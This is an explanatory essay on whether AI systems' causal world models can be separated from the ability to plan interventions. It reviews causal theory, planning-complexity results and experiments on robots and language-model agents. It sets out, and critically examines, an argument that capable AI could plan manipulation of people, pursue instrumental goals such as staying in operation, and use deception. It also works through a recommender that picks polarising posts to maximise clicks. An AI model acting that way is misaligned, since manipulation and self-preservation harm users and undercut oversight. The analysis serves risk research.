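# Whether causal knowledge can be separated from the capacity to plan interventions

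## What a causal model is, what a plan is, and the argument that links them

A causal model describes which variables in some part of the world affect which others, and how strongly. With such a model, one can work out what would happen if somebody intervened to change one of the variables, which a table of statistics alone does not allow. Doctors and economists use causal models, often informal ones, whenever they choose a treatment or a tax rate. Theoretical work since 2024 gives reason to think that sufficiently capable AI systems acquire them too.

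Some people who study the risks of AI worry about systems with accurate causal models of human affairs, because such models contain information about what makes people believe, agree and comply. Some conclude that such a system can plan manipulation, and will do so when manipulation serves its goal. Other researchers reject this inference because they think a machine could represent causes as well as any scientist and still plan nothing. The two sides disagree about whether causal knowledge can be separated from the capacity to plan interventions, and much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the word "plan".

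### Reading a barometer and moving its needle

When the air pressure over a region drops, barometers there fall, and a storm often arrives soon afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses this as a standard case of a spurious regularity, in which the barometer's fall and the storm occur together because the drop in pressure causes both. The barometer does not affect the weather.

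Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pressure is low on 20% of days. The barometer reads "low" on 95% of those days and on 5% of the others. Storms come on 70% of low-pressure days and on 5% of the rest. Someone who sees the barometer read "low" should put the chance of a storm at about 59%, since the reading is good evidence of low pressure. If she instead pushes the needle to "low" herself, the chance of a storm is 18%, the same as before she touched it.

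Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention, conventionally written do(X = x). The two figures are P(storm | reading = low) = 0.59 and P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.18. A causal query is a question about the second kind of quantity.

Such quantities can be calculated from a causal Bayesian network, a common kind of causal model and the one used in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The network is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, plus a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs, here P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). Intervening on the reading removes the middle factor, because the pressure no longer determines the reading, and leaves the other two unchanged. Summing over the two levels of pressure then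 gives a storm probability of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. Setting the pressure to low removes P(pressure) instead and gives a storm probability of 0.7. This difference is what it means, in this framework, for the pressure but not the reading to be a cause of storms.

An intervention must be "surgical", meaning that it changes a second variable, if at all, only by way of the variable that was set. Some deliberate changes fail this test. The same encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets the dial to match. Her dial still predicts storms but has no effect on them. An intervention also doesn't need a human to carry it out. The moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can adjust the moon, and the 70% figure for storms is correct even though nobody can lower the air pressure over a county. A causal model therefore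 contains answers about many interventions that its owner cannot perform.

### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three kinds, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining.

Questions of association are about what one observation tells us about another, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. They have the form P(y | x). *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, gives the example of a customer who buys toothpaste and is therefore more likely to buy floss, which a shop can learn from its receipts alone.

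Questions about interventions, such as what happens if a shop doubles the price of toothpaste, have the form P(y | do(x)). The shop can't settle this question from past receipts, because customers may behave differently once the price has changed. Planning mostly draws on questions of this kind. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) pairs them with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards.

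Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened had things gone differently, given what did happen. One example is whether the aspirin stopped my headache. Even a well-run drug trial usually can't be used to answer that for a particular patient, because nobody can rerun the same afternoon without the pill. Answering it takes a fuller model, with a function for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and unobserved background factors. The same model can also be used to answer the questions about intervention and association.

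The ordering matters because data of one kind usually cannot settle questions of a higher kind. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this for almost all sets of underlying mechanisms. More data of the same kind does not help, and neither does more computing power. For example, a century of paired barometer and storm records is consistent with barometers causing storms. Ruling that out takes an experiment or an assumption about the direction of causation.

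An AI system that learns from recorded data therefore does not have a causal model merely because it has stored a vast number of correlations. It may still have one, because the records may describe experiments, and causes that people have already worked out.

### Policies, plans and regret

Causal models describe what would happen. Choosing what to do takes some further vocabulary, most of it from decision theory.

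Suppose a harbour master must decide each morning whether to close the harbour, using only a barometer reading. Closing costs 1 unit, and a storm while the harbour is open costs 4. Her *policy* is the rule she uses to choose an action from what she observes, such as "close when the reading is low". *Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is, here the cost with a minus sign. With the figures above, closing on low readings costs 0.41 units a day on average, and no other rule based on the barometer does better. Never closing costs 0.72. The *regret* of a policy is the expected utility, E[U], of the best available policy minus that of the policy itself, so never closing has a regret of 0.72 − 0.41 = 0.31.

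*Planning* means searching for an action, or a sequence of actions, whose predicted results score well on a goal. The harbour master has only four rules to compare, which barely counts as planning. Longer problems need a *world model*, which predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. It can be used to answer only causal queries about the effects of the agent's own actions, and a planner can apply it repeatedly to look many steps ahead.

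The world model and the planner do different jobs. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of several hundred works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the model descriptive and the planner normative, because only the planner needs an objective. One model can serve many planners with different aims, and a weather emulator is a world model with no planner. A system may not have a separate part for each role, though. Chu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning systems with world models typically learn the model and the policy together.

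A system's *affordances* are the actions it can take and the channels through which its outputs reach the world. The harbour master's affordances include closing the harbour but not lowering the air pressure.

### From causal models to danger, in five steps

The worrying argument combines steps from different authors, who do not all draw the same conclusion from them. The steps are as follows.

1. Systems that stay competent when conditions change must have learned causal models.
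2. From a causal model one can work out what each intervention would do.
3. So a system that has a causal model can find effective interventions for any goal.
4. For many goals, the effective interventions include manipulating people and gaining resources.
5. So causal knowledge brings the danger, and limiting causal knowledge would limit the danger.

The harbour example shows why premise 1 is plausible. As long as nothing changes, the harbour master can follow her rule without knowing why it works. Suppose somebody then jams the needle at "low" and tells her so. Her old rule now closes the harbour every day at a cost of 1, while staying open costs 0.72. To see that she should keep the harbour open, she has to know that the needle does not cause the storms. Richens and Everitt turned this sort of reasoning into a theorem about systems that keep their regret low across a large range of such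 changes. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem about agents that can achieve many multi-step goals.

Premise 2 is close to a definition. Premise 3 is also supported by a theorem, the converse of the one for premise 1. Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model that includes all the common causes is enough to identify the best policies for any utility function over its variables, with no further data. They suggest that this could explain how narrow training leads to broad competence. In their slides on the paper, Richens and Everitt (2024) list the step from robustness to general competence as a conjecture. They also list, as a consequence for ethics, that robust agents can understand harm and manipulation.

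They mean this last point mostly as good news for safety methods, though the case for alarm begins with the same theorem. Formal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation use causal models, and critics have doubted that anyone could obtain the models needed to apply them. If capable systems must already contain such models, researchers may be able to extract them.

Premise 4 is the old idea of instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals tend to share some subgoals, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) adds that deception can advance many of these subgoals.

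The conclusion makes two claims that need different support. Even if premises 1 to 4 show that causal knowledge is enough to produce the danger, it does not follow that removing the knowledge removes the danger, just as removing petrol from a house does not make it safe from fire. The second claim requires that manipulation depend on a causal model, which is not among the four premises. Premise 1 also counts against the proposed remedy, because if it is true, a system with less causal knowledge will fail more often when conditions change.

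### Four things "capacity to plan" can mean

Even the argument that causal knowledge brings the danger is valid only if "can find effective interventions" means the same thing throughout, and the phrase has at least four possible meanings.

Suppose an AI system is trained to forecast how a ten-member committee will vote on a grant, and its causal model is good enough to give the probability that the grant passes if a particular member receives a particular letter. The system might have the capacity to plan how to influence the vote in the sense that it *holds the information*. What it has learned determines which letters would work, even if no part of the system ever works this out.

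Richens and Everitt describe a sufficiently robust policy as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that an outsider who could observe the policy under enough changed conditions could reconstruct the model from it. The result does not depend on whether the system consults anything like a causal graph when it acts. Premise 1 is well supported in this sense, which is also all that premise 2 requires.

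*Computing the plan* takes more work. If each of the ten members might receive one of five letters or none, there are about 60 million combinations, even ignoring the order of posting. Estimating the effect of one combination takes a single causal query, while finding the best one requires a search. *Theories of impact for causality in AI safety*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, bases a proposal for monitoring AI plans on the fact that evaluating a given policy is often much easier than searching for the optimal one.

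Premise 3 depends on this sense. Richens and Everitt prove that the model and the goal together determine which policies are best. The words "so the system can find them" add a claim about search that is not in the theorem. This addition is harmless for small problems, but for others it is an empirical claim about what a particular system can calculate and in how many steps. The theorem also takes the utility function as given, so someone or something has to supply the goal before the system can compute a plan.

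A system may hold the information and even compute the plan without having a reason to pursue it, just as a toxicologist can know how to poison people without wanting to. The philosopher David Hume gave the classic account of this gap in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he called reason the "slave of the passions". On his account, we want to perform an action as a means only because we suppose that it causes something else we desire, and we stop caring about the action if we learn that it would not. Causal belief can direct that underlying desire but cannot supply it. For an AI system, the analogue of a desire might be an objective built in by training or one that a user types in. Researchers who use causal graphs to study incentives have a precise term related to wanting something as a means. An "instrumental control incentive" exists when an optimal decision gains utility by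 influencing some variable on the way to its goal.

Premise 4 depends on this sense more than its wording suggests. It is about what would serve many goals, so it supports a prediction about the committee forecaster only if we also assume that the forecaster has one of those goals. A system trained only to forecast votes accurately may not have any of them.

The last sense is *being able to act*. A forecaster that cannot send letters is like the meteorologist, who knows what low pressure would do but cannot change the pressure. Premise 4 also relies on this sense, because which interventions are effective depends on which are available. But even a forecaster that cannot send letters may be able to act, because if committee members read the forecasts, publishing one affects the vote.

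To cause harm by carrying out a plan itself, a system needs all four, and premise 1 covers only the information. A person can supply some of what is missing, for instance by asking the forecaster which letters would work and then posting them. The person then provides the reason and the ability to act, and the system provides what it knows and perhaps the search.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes these distinctions with three categories instead of the committee example's four. It defines agency by these "pillars", each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions available. A scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others, all else being equal. A chess engine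 has it because it prefers winning to losing. By the paper's account, a classifier trained in the ordinary way to assign accurate probabilities does not have it, but one whose designers give double weight to one of the classes does. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences from existing knowledge.

Goal-directedness and affordances directly match two of the senses above, the reason to pursue a plan and the ability to act. Intelligence includes both holding the information and computing with it. This grouping suits the proposal for a predictor called the Scientist AI, which would be highly intelligent but have little goal-directedness and few affordances. It is too coarse for judging premise 3, which concerns the difference between storing an answer and working it out.

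Fornasiere and colleagues start from the idea that removing any one pillar substantially reduces the risks. A system with no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with no goals has no reason to use its affordances toward any particular end. These claims are hard to dispute for the extreme cases, but they don't establish how far a real system can be from the extreme and still be safe, or whether training that strengthens one pillar will leave the others unchanged. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. In their view, a language model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but it can easily become so through reinforcement learning or through surrounding software that sets it a task.

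A defender of the five-step argument can therefore accept every distinction and reply that the four capacities tend to appear together, because companies train systems to get things done and then give them tools. The theorems behind premise 1 do not settle whether this is so. They assume a system that already scores well on some utility function, but the system need not have a goal beyond answering accurately. Richens and Everitt count classification among the tasks their theorem covers, and the utility in classification can simply be the accuracy of the answer. Their result applies equally to a forecaster and to a harbour master, provided each performs well under enough changes in the weather.

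## How a causal model is turned into a plan, and what that costs

People who think that causal knowledge and planning cannot be separated can cite the theorem behind premise 3, which says that a causal model with no missing common causes identifies the best policy for any utility function over its variables. Richens and Everitt's version (their Theorem 3) covers any known change to the mechanisms in the model as well as present conditions. If every probability in the model is only within a small distance ε of the true one, the model still identifies policies whose regret grows in proportion to ε, so halving the errors roughly halves the most that a planner can lose by trusting the model.

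The theorem's converse lets an observer reconstruct a causal model from a sufficiently robust policy. An observer could therefore study a system that pursues one goal well under enough changed conditions, reconstruct the causal model, and then use the theorem to work out the best policy for any other goal that depends on the same variables. This means that a system that is robustly good at something harmless contains the information somebody would need to do harm in the same domain.

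In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) argues that only causal laws can ground the difference between strategies that work and strategies that don't. Laws of association, which record how often two things occur together, are too weak to do this, she says. She begins with a letter from a company that insured college teachers. The company wrote that its policyholders lived longer than other insured people, but that it would be untrue to tell Cartwright that buying a policy would lengthen her life. In another example, canal builders in Central America discovered that spraying oil on swamps checks malaria and that burying contaminated blankets does not.

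She illustrates the weakness with smoking and heart disease. To take invented figures, suppose that 80% of smokers exercise but only 20% of non-smokers do. Among people who exercise, 6% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers get heart disease. Among people who don't exercise, the rates are 22% and 20%. Smoking adds two percentage points to the risk in both groups, yet smokers overall have a lower rate of heart disease than non-smokers, at 9.2% against 16.8%. Someone planning from the overall figures would therefore take up smoking to reduce their risk of heart disease.

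*Humean Effective Strategies* (Hoefer 2003) defends a version of the view Cartwright attacks, that causation is nothing more than regular patterns of events. That dispute is about what causal laws are, and a planner can ignore it. It matters more here that effectiveness, in Cartwright's sense, does not depend on anyone's aims. Spreading oil on the swamps would reduce malaria even if nobody wanted to reduce it. Her argument links causal laws to the strategies that would work, but it leaves open whether someone who knows the laws has found those strategies.

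### Two queries and a comparison

In a small problem, finding a plan takes almost no computation. Suppose a recommender, the software that selects what a social media user sees, can show either a neutral post or a polarising one. Its causal model includes how each post affects whether the user clicks today and how it affects the user's politics. The model also includes the probability that the user clicks on a later post, which is 0.9 for a polarised user and 0.5 for any other user.

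| | Neutral post | Polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click today | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the user becomes polarised | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a later click | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Expected clicks in total | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The third row follows from the other figures. For the neutral post it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, and for the polarising post it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Each total answers one causal query, of the form E[clicks | do(post)]. Turning the two answers into a policy takes one more line of code, such as `max(posts, key=expected_clicks)`, and that line selects the polarising post. It doesn't mention polarisation, and a programmer could have written it for a shop or a weather service. (Counting only today's clicks would reverse the choice.)

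The example also shows why moderate errors in the model do little to protect the user. If p is the chance that the polarising post polarises somebody, the post's total is 1 + 0.4p clicks. The true value of p is 0.5, and the recommender switches to the neutral post only if the model puts p below 0.35. If the model puts it at 0.3, the polarising post appears to yield 1.12 clicks, so the recommender shows the neutral one and loses 0.06 clicks. More generally, if a model misjudges the value of every policy by at most e, the policy that looks best in the model is at most 2e worse than the true best. For small errors, e shrinks in proportion to the errors in the individual probabilities.

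The theorem does not strictly cover the recommender, because Richens and Everitt simplify their analysis by assuming that the decision does not influence the environment on which the utility depends. This holds for the harbour master, since closing the harbour doesn't change the weather, but manipulation always violates it because it works by changing the person. However, they expect their results on getting from good policies to causal models to extend to such cases. Extending the step from model to policy is elementary if the model covers the effects of the decision, because one can compute the expected utility of each option and choose the option with the highest.

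But the assumption hides how much computation planning can take. When one action changes the situation for the next, a planner has to compare whole courses of action rather than single actions. Richens and Everitt note that a finite number of causal queries is always enough to find an optimal policy, but a finite number can still be very large.

### Counting the queries

If the recommender shows one post a day and chooses from k posts, there are kᵀ possible sequences over T days. With 20 posts and 30 days, there are about 10³⁹. A computer evaluating a billion sequences a second would take more than a trillion times the age of the universe to evaluate them all.

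Nobody would do it that way, because most of that work is repetition. If all that matters about the user on a given day is whether she is polarised, then the best posts for the rest of the month depend only on that, however she got there. *Dynamic programming* exploits this by working backwards from the last day. Write V(s, t) for the most clicks that the recommender can expect from day t onwards if the user is in state s, and r(s, a) for the expected clicks today from showing post a. Then

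V(s, t) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, do(a)) × V(s′, t + 1) ],

where the sum runs over tomorrow's possible states s′. On the last day the second term is zero, so the best post for each state is easy to find. That gives V for the last day, which supplies what the calculation needs for the day before, and so on back to the first. With two states, twenty posts and thirty days there are 1,200 values to compute.

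The saving depends on having few states. The work in dynamic programming grows at least in proportion to the number of states, and n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten variables give 1,024 states, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) identify this growth as one reason AI researchers doubted that such methods could handle problems of reasonable size. Their running example is an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. Six features give its world 400 states, and twenty more yes-or-no features would give it more than 400 million.

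Most of their survey covers ways around the problem, and these rely on structure. The committee forecaster, for example, has 60 million possible combinations of letters. If each member responds only to her own letter and votes independently, the best combination can be found with 60 queries, by testing six options for each of the ten members separately. This shortcut fails if the members show each other their letters.

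Whether the shortcut is available depends on which variables affect which, and a causal graph records this. Causal knowledge therefore helps with searching for a plan as well as with scoring the candidates, which is a point in favour of the view that causal knowledge and the capacity to plan interventions are inseparable. It helps with the search only when the problem can be split into parts in this way.

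### When the full model is on the table

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) is the classic study of how hard planning is when the planner knows everything relevant. STRIPS, a simple language for planning problems that dates from 1971, describes the world as a list of conditions, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some conditions true or false. The planner knows the starting state and every action, and nothing happens by chance. In this report's terms, the planner has a complete and exact causal model in a compact form.

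Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that every problem in the class translates efficiently into this one, so a fast general method for planning would give a fast method for all of them. Hardly any computer scientists expect such a method to exist.

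The proof encodes the individual steps of a computer program as actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the program ends with a "yes". Determining whether a goal is reachable can therefore be as hard as determining the result of a long computation. The plans can also be extremely long. Suppose a row of 40 switches starts with all of them off. A switch can be turned on only if every switch to its right is already on, and turning it on turns all of those off again. These short rules give the exact effect of every action, but the shortest way to get all 40 switches on takes about 1.1 trillion moves.

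Chess illustrates the same gap. Its rules fit on a few pages and determine the result of every legal move. They also determine the best move in every position, which enough computation could find in principle. But someone who has just learned the rules will play badly, and no computer has worked out perfect play from the opening position. Chess differs from the problem Bylander studied because it involves an opponent, though in both cases a planner can predict the result of each step perfectly and still not know which step to take.

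Planning stays hard even when actions are simple. Bylander found that it is still PSPACE-complete when every action has only two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, it is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large family of puzzles whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) treats the exact difficulty of this case as an open question. Planning gets somewhat easier if actions can only make conditions true, never false, because no plan then needs more steps than there are conditions. Choosing which conditions to make true is still hard.

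Some of the hard cases resemble practical problems. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* describes the test problems for a 2004 planning competition, including one about airport ground traffic. Deciding whether every aircraft can reach its parking position is PSPACE-complete, even when all of them have just landed and the only safety rule is that no two may occupy neighbouring stretches of taxiway. In another problem, from mobile telephony, checking whether a plan exists is quick, but finding the fastest plan is much harder.

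Planning takes still more computation when actions have uncertain effects. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) analyses this case for compact models. Even checking whether a fixed sequence of actions reaches the goal with a required probability is complete for the class PP, whose problems amount to determining whether most of an exponentially large set of possible outcomes are favourable. Finding such a sequence is complete for a class that is probably harder still, in which a computer has to guess a plan and then carry out that check. With no limit on the size of the plan, the problem is EXP-complete, which means that provably no polynomial-time method can solve every case.

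So answering one causal query in a large model can take a lot of computation, even before any search begins. This matters less in practice than the classification suggests, because a planner can estimate the probability of success by running the model many times with random outcomes and counting the successes. The estimate is good unless that probability is very low or very close to the required level.

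More foresight can make optimal planning harder to compute. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns, before it acts, exactly which states every possible sequence of its next few actions would lead to, chance events included. Computing an optimal policy takes polynomial time with one step of this foresight but is NP-hard with two or more. The agent can still do as well as before by ignoring the extra information.

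These results all concern the worst case, so they offer little reassurance. Brafman and Domshlak observe in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* that many planning systems work well across a wide range of domains despite the PSPACE result. They report Bylander's own explanation that successful planners exploit the peculiarities of each domain. Human manipulators can't solve PSPACE-complete problems quickly either, but they succeed because they need only a plan that works on the person in front of them, not the best possible one. A recommender can likewise gain by choosing the better of two posts today without considering the 10³⁹ ways to fill the month.

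### Perfect prediction and a poor score

Predicting and planning are also separate in problems of ordinary size. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners on sixteen simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Most of their experiments used learned world models that predict a compressed description of what the camera will show after each action. Bad predictions are the obvious explanation when a planner fails with a learned model, so the researchers tested this by replacing the model with the simulator itself, which by definition predicts perfectly.

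The planner generated 100 candidate action sequences, each five steps long, and ran them all in the simulator. It scored each sequence by how close the hand and the objects came to a target state taken from an expert's demonstration of the task. It kept the ten best and generated new candidates that resembled them. After three such rounds, the robot carried out the first step, and the planner started again from the new situation.

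With perfect prediction and the target five steps ahead on the demonstration, the robot completed the task in 92% of episodes. Success fell to 41% when the target was twenty steps ahead and the simulated sequences were still five steps long. On the three tasks the learned models had not trained on, success fell from 70% to 10%. The learned world model reached 40% overall with the distant target, so perfect prediction added only one percentage point at that distance.

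The problem was the score, which measured distance to the target. Distance is a sensible guide only if good actions always reduce it, and often they don't. A robot may have to move its gripper away from its final position to grasp an object. Also, when the target is far beyond the end of every simulated sequence, promising and hopeless sequences finish at about the same distance from it, so the planner has little basis for choosing between them.

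Simulating further ahead recovered part of the loss. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, the planner with the exact simulator succeeded in 3.8% of episodes when it looked five steps ahead. When it looked twenty steps ahead and tried fewer candidates to keep the total amount of simulation the same, success rose to 46%. With four times as much simulation, success reached 55%. With the learned model, success rose less, from 17% to 29% and then 37%.

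Closer targets helped even more. With the learned model and a five-step horizon, Alrasheed and colleagues raised success on the sixteen tasks from 30% to 76% by replacing a picture of the finished task with a series of subgoals, each five steps ahead. The subgoals came from an expert's demonstration, so the expert had already done much of the planning. The model was still essential, since in a related comparison a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained model succeeded in 0.8% of episodes. Improving other parts of the system did not help the planner reach more distant targets. Making the learned predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend the distance at which they distinguished good actions from random ones. On three tasks where the planner always failed, considering ten times as many candidates produced no successes.

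Two papers from August 2026 point to the same conclusion on a much simpler problem. Both study LeWorldModel, a small world model, in a simulation of two rooms joined by one door. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compares three trained versions of the model. For nearby goals, the planner did better with versions that predicted one step ahead more accurately, reaching 78% of goals with the least accurate version and 94% with the most accurate. For distant goals with a generous time limit, it reached 80% with the least accurate version, but only 14% and 26% with the other two. The least accurate version also used one past image instead of three, so accuracy may not be the whole explanation.

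A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), again traced the problem to the planner's score. The planner measured progress by the distance between the model's compressed descriptions of two images. That number stopped rising once the real distance reached about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could count as progress. Singh replaced it with an estimate of how many steps separate two images, learned from recordings of movement through the rooms. Success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98% with no retraining of the world model, which already contained the necessary information about position. On the original developers' version of the world model, whose predictions drifted more, the same kind of score reached only 34%, while a simpler one based on position reached 70%. These results come from one toy environment, with a single training run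 for each version.

Sometimes the fault lies in the model's predictions rather than the score. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*. They set a recorded outcome as the goal, then looked for slight changes to the original action that the model predicted would bring the result even closer to that goal. Such changes were easy to find, but in the simulator the altered actions ended farther from the goal. Adding a penalty for this error during training improved planning in all four of their environments, in one case from 82% to 96%.

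This qualifies what the robot experiments show about causal models. The theorem at the start of this section requires every probability in the model to be nearly right, including those for actions that are rare in the training data. A model can have a low average error on recorded actions without meeting this requirement, and a search for high-scoring actions will tend to find the places where the model is wrong. Some failures of planning with learned world models therefore happen because the system lacks a good causal model. The drop from 92% to 41% is clearer evidence that causal knowledge can be separated from planning, because the model in that case had no errors.

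### Adding the search afterwards

One objection is that the distinction between holding causal information and computing a plan from it is real but matters little in practice, because planners are generic and easy to obtain. The code in the robot experiments generates random actions, scores them and keeps the best, and it would run unchanged on a model of something other than drawers. Anybody who can query a causal model can attach such a planner to it, and anybody with more money can run it for longer. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who advocates building AI systems that only make predictions, grants that somebody could turn a predictor into a policy.

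The reply is right for short problems. Choosing between the recommender's two posts takes a single comparison. Even checking all 60 million of the committee's combinations would take only about 17 hours at a thousand queries a second. A company that keeps this kind of forecaster therefore can't count on the best set of letters staying uncomputed, because someone could find it by leaving the forecaster running overnight.

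Extra computation helps little with longer problems. With twenty posts to choose from each day, every additional day multiplies the number of sequences by twenty, so a computer a thousand times faster would extend an exhaustive search by only about two days. If computer scientists are right about PSPACE, no general-purpose search avoids this growth in the worst case.

A good way to judge unfinished plans makes a long search feasible. The function V in the dynamic programming formula would be ideal. A planner that had it would never need to look more than one step ahead, since V already accounts for everything that could follow. But computing V exactly requires solving the original problem, so the planner needs another source for a usable approximation. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how available such approximations are.

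A good score can sometimes be learned from ordinary recordings. Singh learned a nearly perfect one for the two rooms this way and ran every experiment on a laptop. This score worked where plain distance failed because it accounted for the wall between the rooms, which a planner has to go round. In other cases a planner can use another system's suggestions. Alrasheed and colleagues used the world model to choose, at each step, among eight actions proposed by a separate system that had learned from demonstrations. Success on the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements it rose only from 2.5% to about 6%, because nearly all the proposals were bad and choosing carefully among them could not help much.

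Plans to influence people vary in the same way. A recommender that optimizes only for clicks gets a new count every day, which measures its progress. Sales manuals and accounts of confidence tricks describe the intermediate stages of many schemes, and the training data for language models contains plenty of such text. In these cases, the reply may well be right about how easy it is to add search to a good causal model. A scheme that produces its only result after many months, and that resembles nothing anyone has written about, provides neither a running score nor a list of stages. A planner could then have an accurate model of every person involved and still be in the same position as the beginner at chess.

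## When knowing the effects of actions does not lead to acting on them

The robots in the previous section failed because their planner could not pick out good actions, even when it predicted the result of each one perfectly. Other systems work out which action is best and write it down, but then do something else. If such failures were common and lasting, a system could hold causal information, compute a plan from it and still pose little danger, because it would not carry out the plan.

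### The right calculation and the wrong button

Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured it in Gemma2 27B, a Google language model, using a *bandit* task, named after slot machines. The model chooses among coloured buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own fixed average, and tries to collect as much reward as it can in 50 presses. Each press gives information about only one button, so the model has to balance pressing the best button so far against testing others that might be better.

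Under a standard rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", the player scores every button and presses the one with the highest score. The score is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of presses and n is the number for that button. Suppose after 20 presses a player has pressed red ten times for an average of 0.5, and blue twice for an average of 0.2. Red scores 0.5 + 0.77 = 1.27 and blue scores 0.2 + 1.73 = 1.93, so between the two the player should press blue. An untried button gets an unlimited bonus, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

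Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 to write out this rule, compute the scores and act on them. In 87% of its written calculations, the right button got the highest score. Yet when the calculation was right, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. It made what the researchers call the greedy choice, pressing the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction). Under these definitions, the greedy choice can differ from the correct one only when the model has never pressed the correct button.

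So the gap is narrower than its name suggests, because Gemma2 failed to act on its calculations mostly when they favored a button it had not tried. When the researchers began each game by trying every button once, the model's results came close to those of UCB.

The model had the information and had computed the answer. It had been instructed to maximise reward and could press any button. Its good results after the forced start suggest that the instruction did give it a working goal. Something else has to connect a computed answer to the action that follows, and in this model that connection was unreliable.

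Schmied and colleagues reduced regret in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2 by fine-tuning them with reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning. Adding a bonus for untried buttons during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Fine-tuning on 32,000 recorded games by a player following UCB lowered regret to about UCB's level. The researchers credit reinforcement learning with narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but their main evidence is indirect, because they ran the calculation test on the 27-billion-parameter model and trained only the smaller ones.

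### Editing the reasoning and editing the hidden states

The evidence of Gemma2's knowledge came from what it wrote. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also looked for evidence inside a model. They put gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, in a nine-by-nine text maze where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole map at every step and made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs.

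To estimate what the model represented about its situation, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read facts such as "holding the key" from its internal activations. They estimated how much it valued each situation from the moves it chose. The *belief-action gap* combines the two:

R = max over a′ of E[g(s′ | a′)] − E[g(s′ | a)].

Here a is the move the model made, s′ is the state a move leads to, and g is the estimated value of that state. The average runs over the possible current states, weighted by the probes' estimates. The result is a form of regret that compares the model's move with the best move according to the model's estimated beliefs and values.

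The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The probes found no evidence that the gap shrank because the model had formed a clearer representation of its position. On states held out of their training, they identified the exact square 35% of the time before the reasoning and 13% afterwards.

The exact sizes deserve little weight. The value estimates correctly predicted 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in estimating what the model valued. The two averages are also harder to compare because they come from separately fitted value models.

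The model's answers to direct questions provide simpler evidence. In three cases it chose to move into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model favoured as its reasoning went on. In 161 instances this changed from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of these the model's answers to all six questions about its current state stayed correct throughout.

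The researchers then tested what controls the choice by pasting the reasoning from one decision into another where the model had made a different move. The model gave the move that matched the pasted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence could have nearly as much effect. When the sentence stated that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if it had given its original move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even if that probability had been 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

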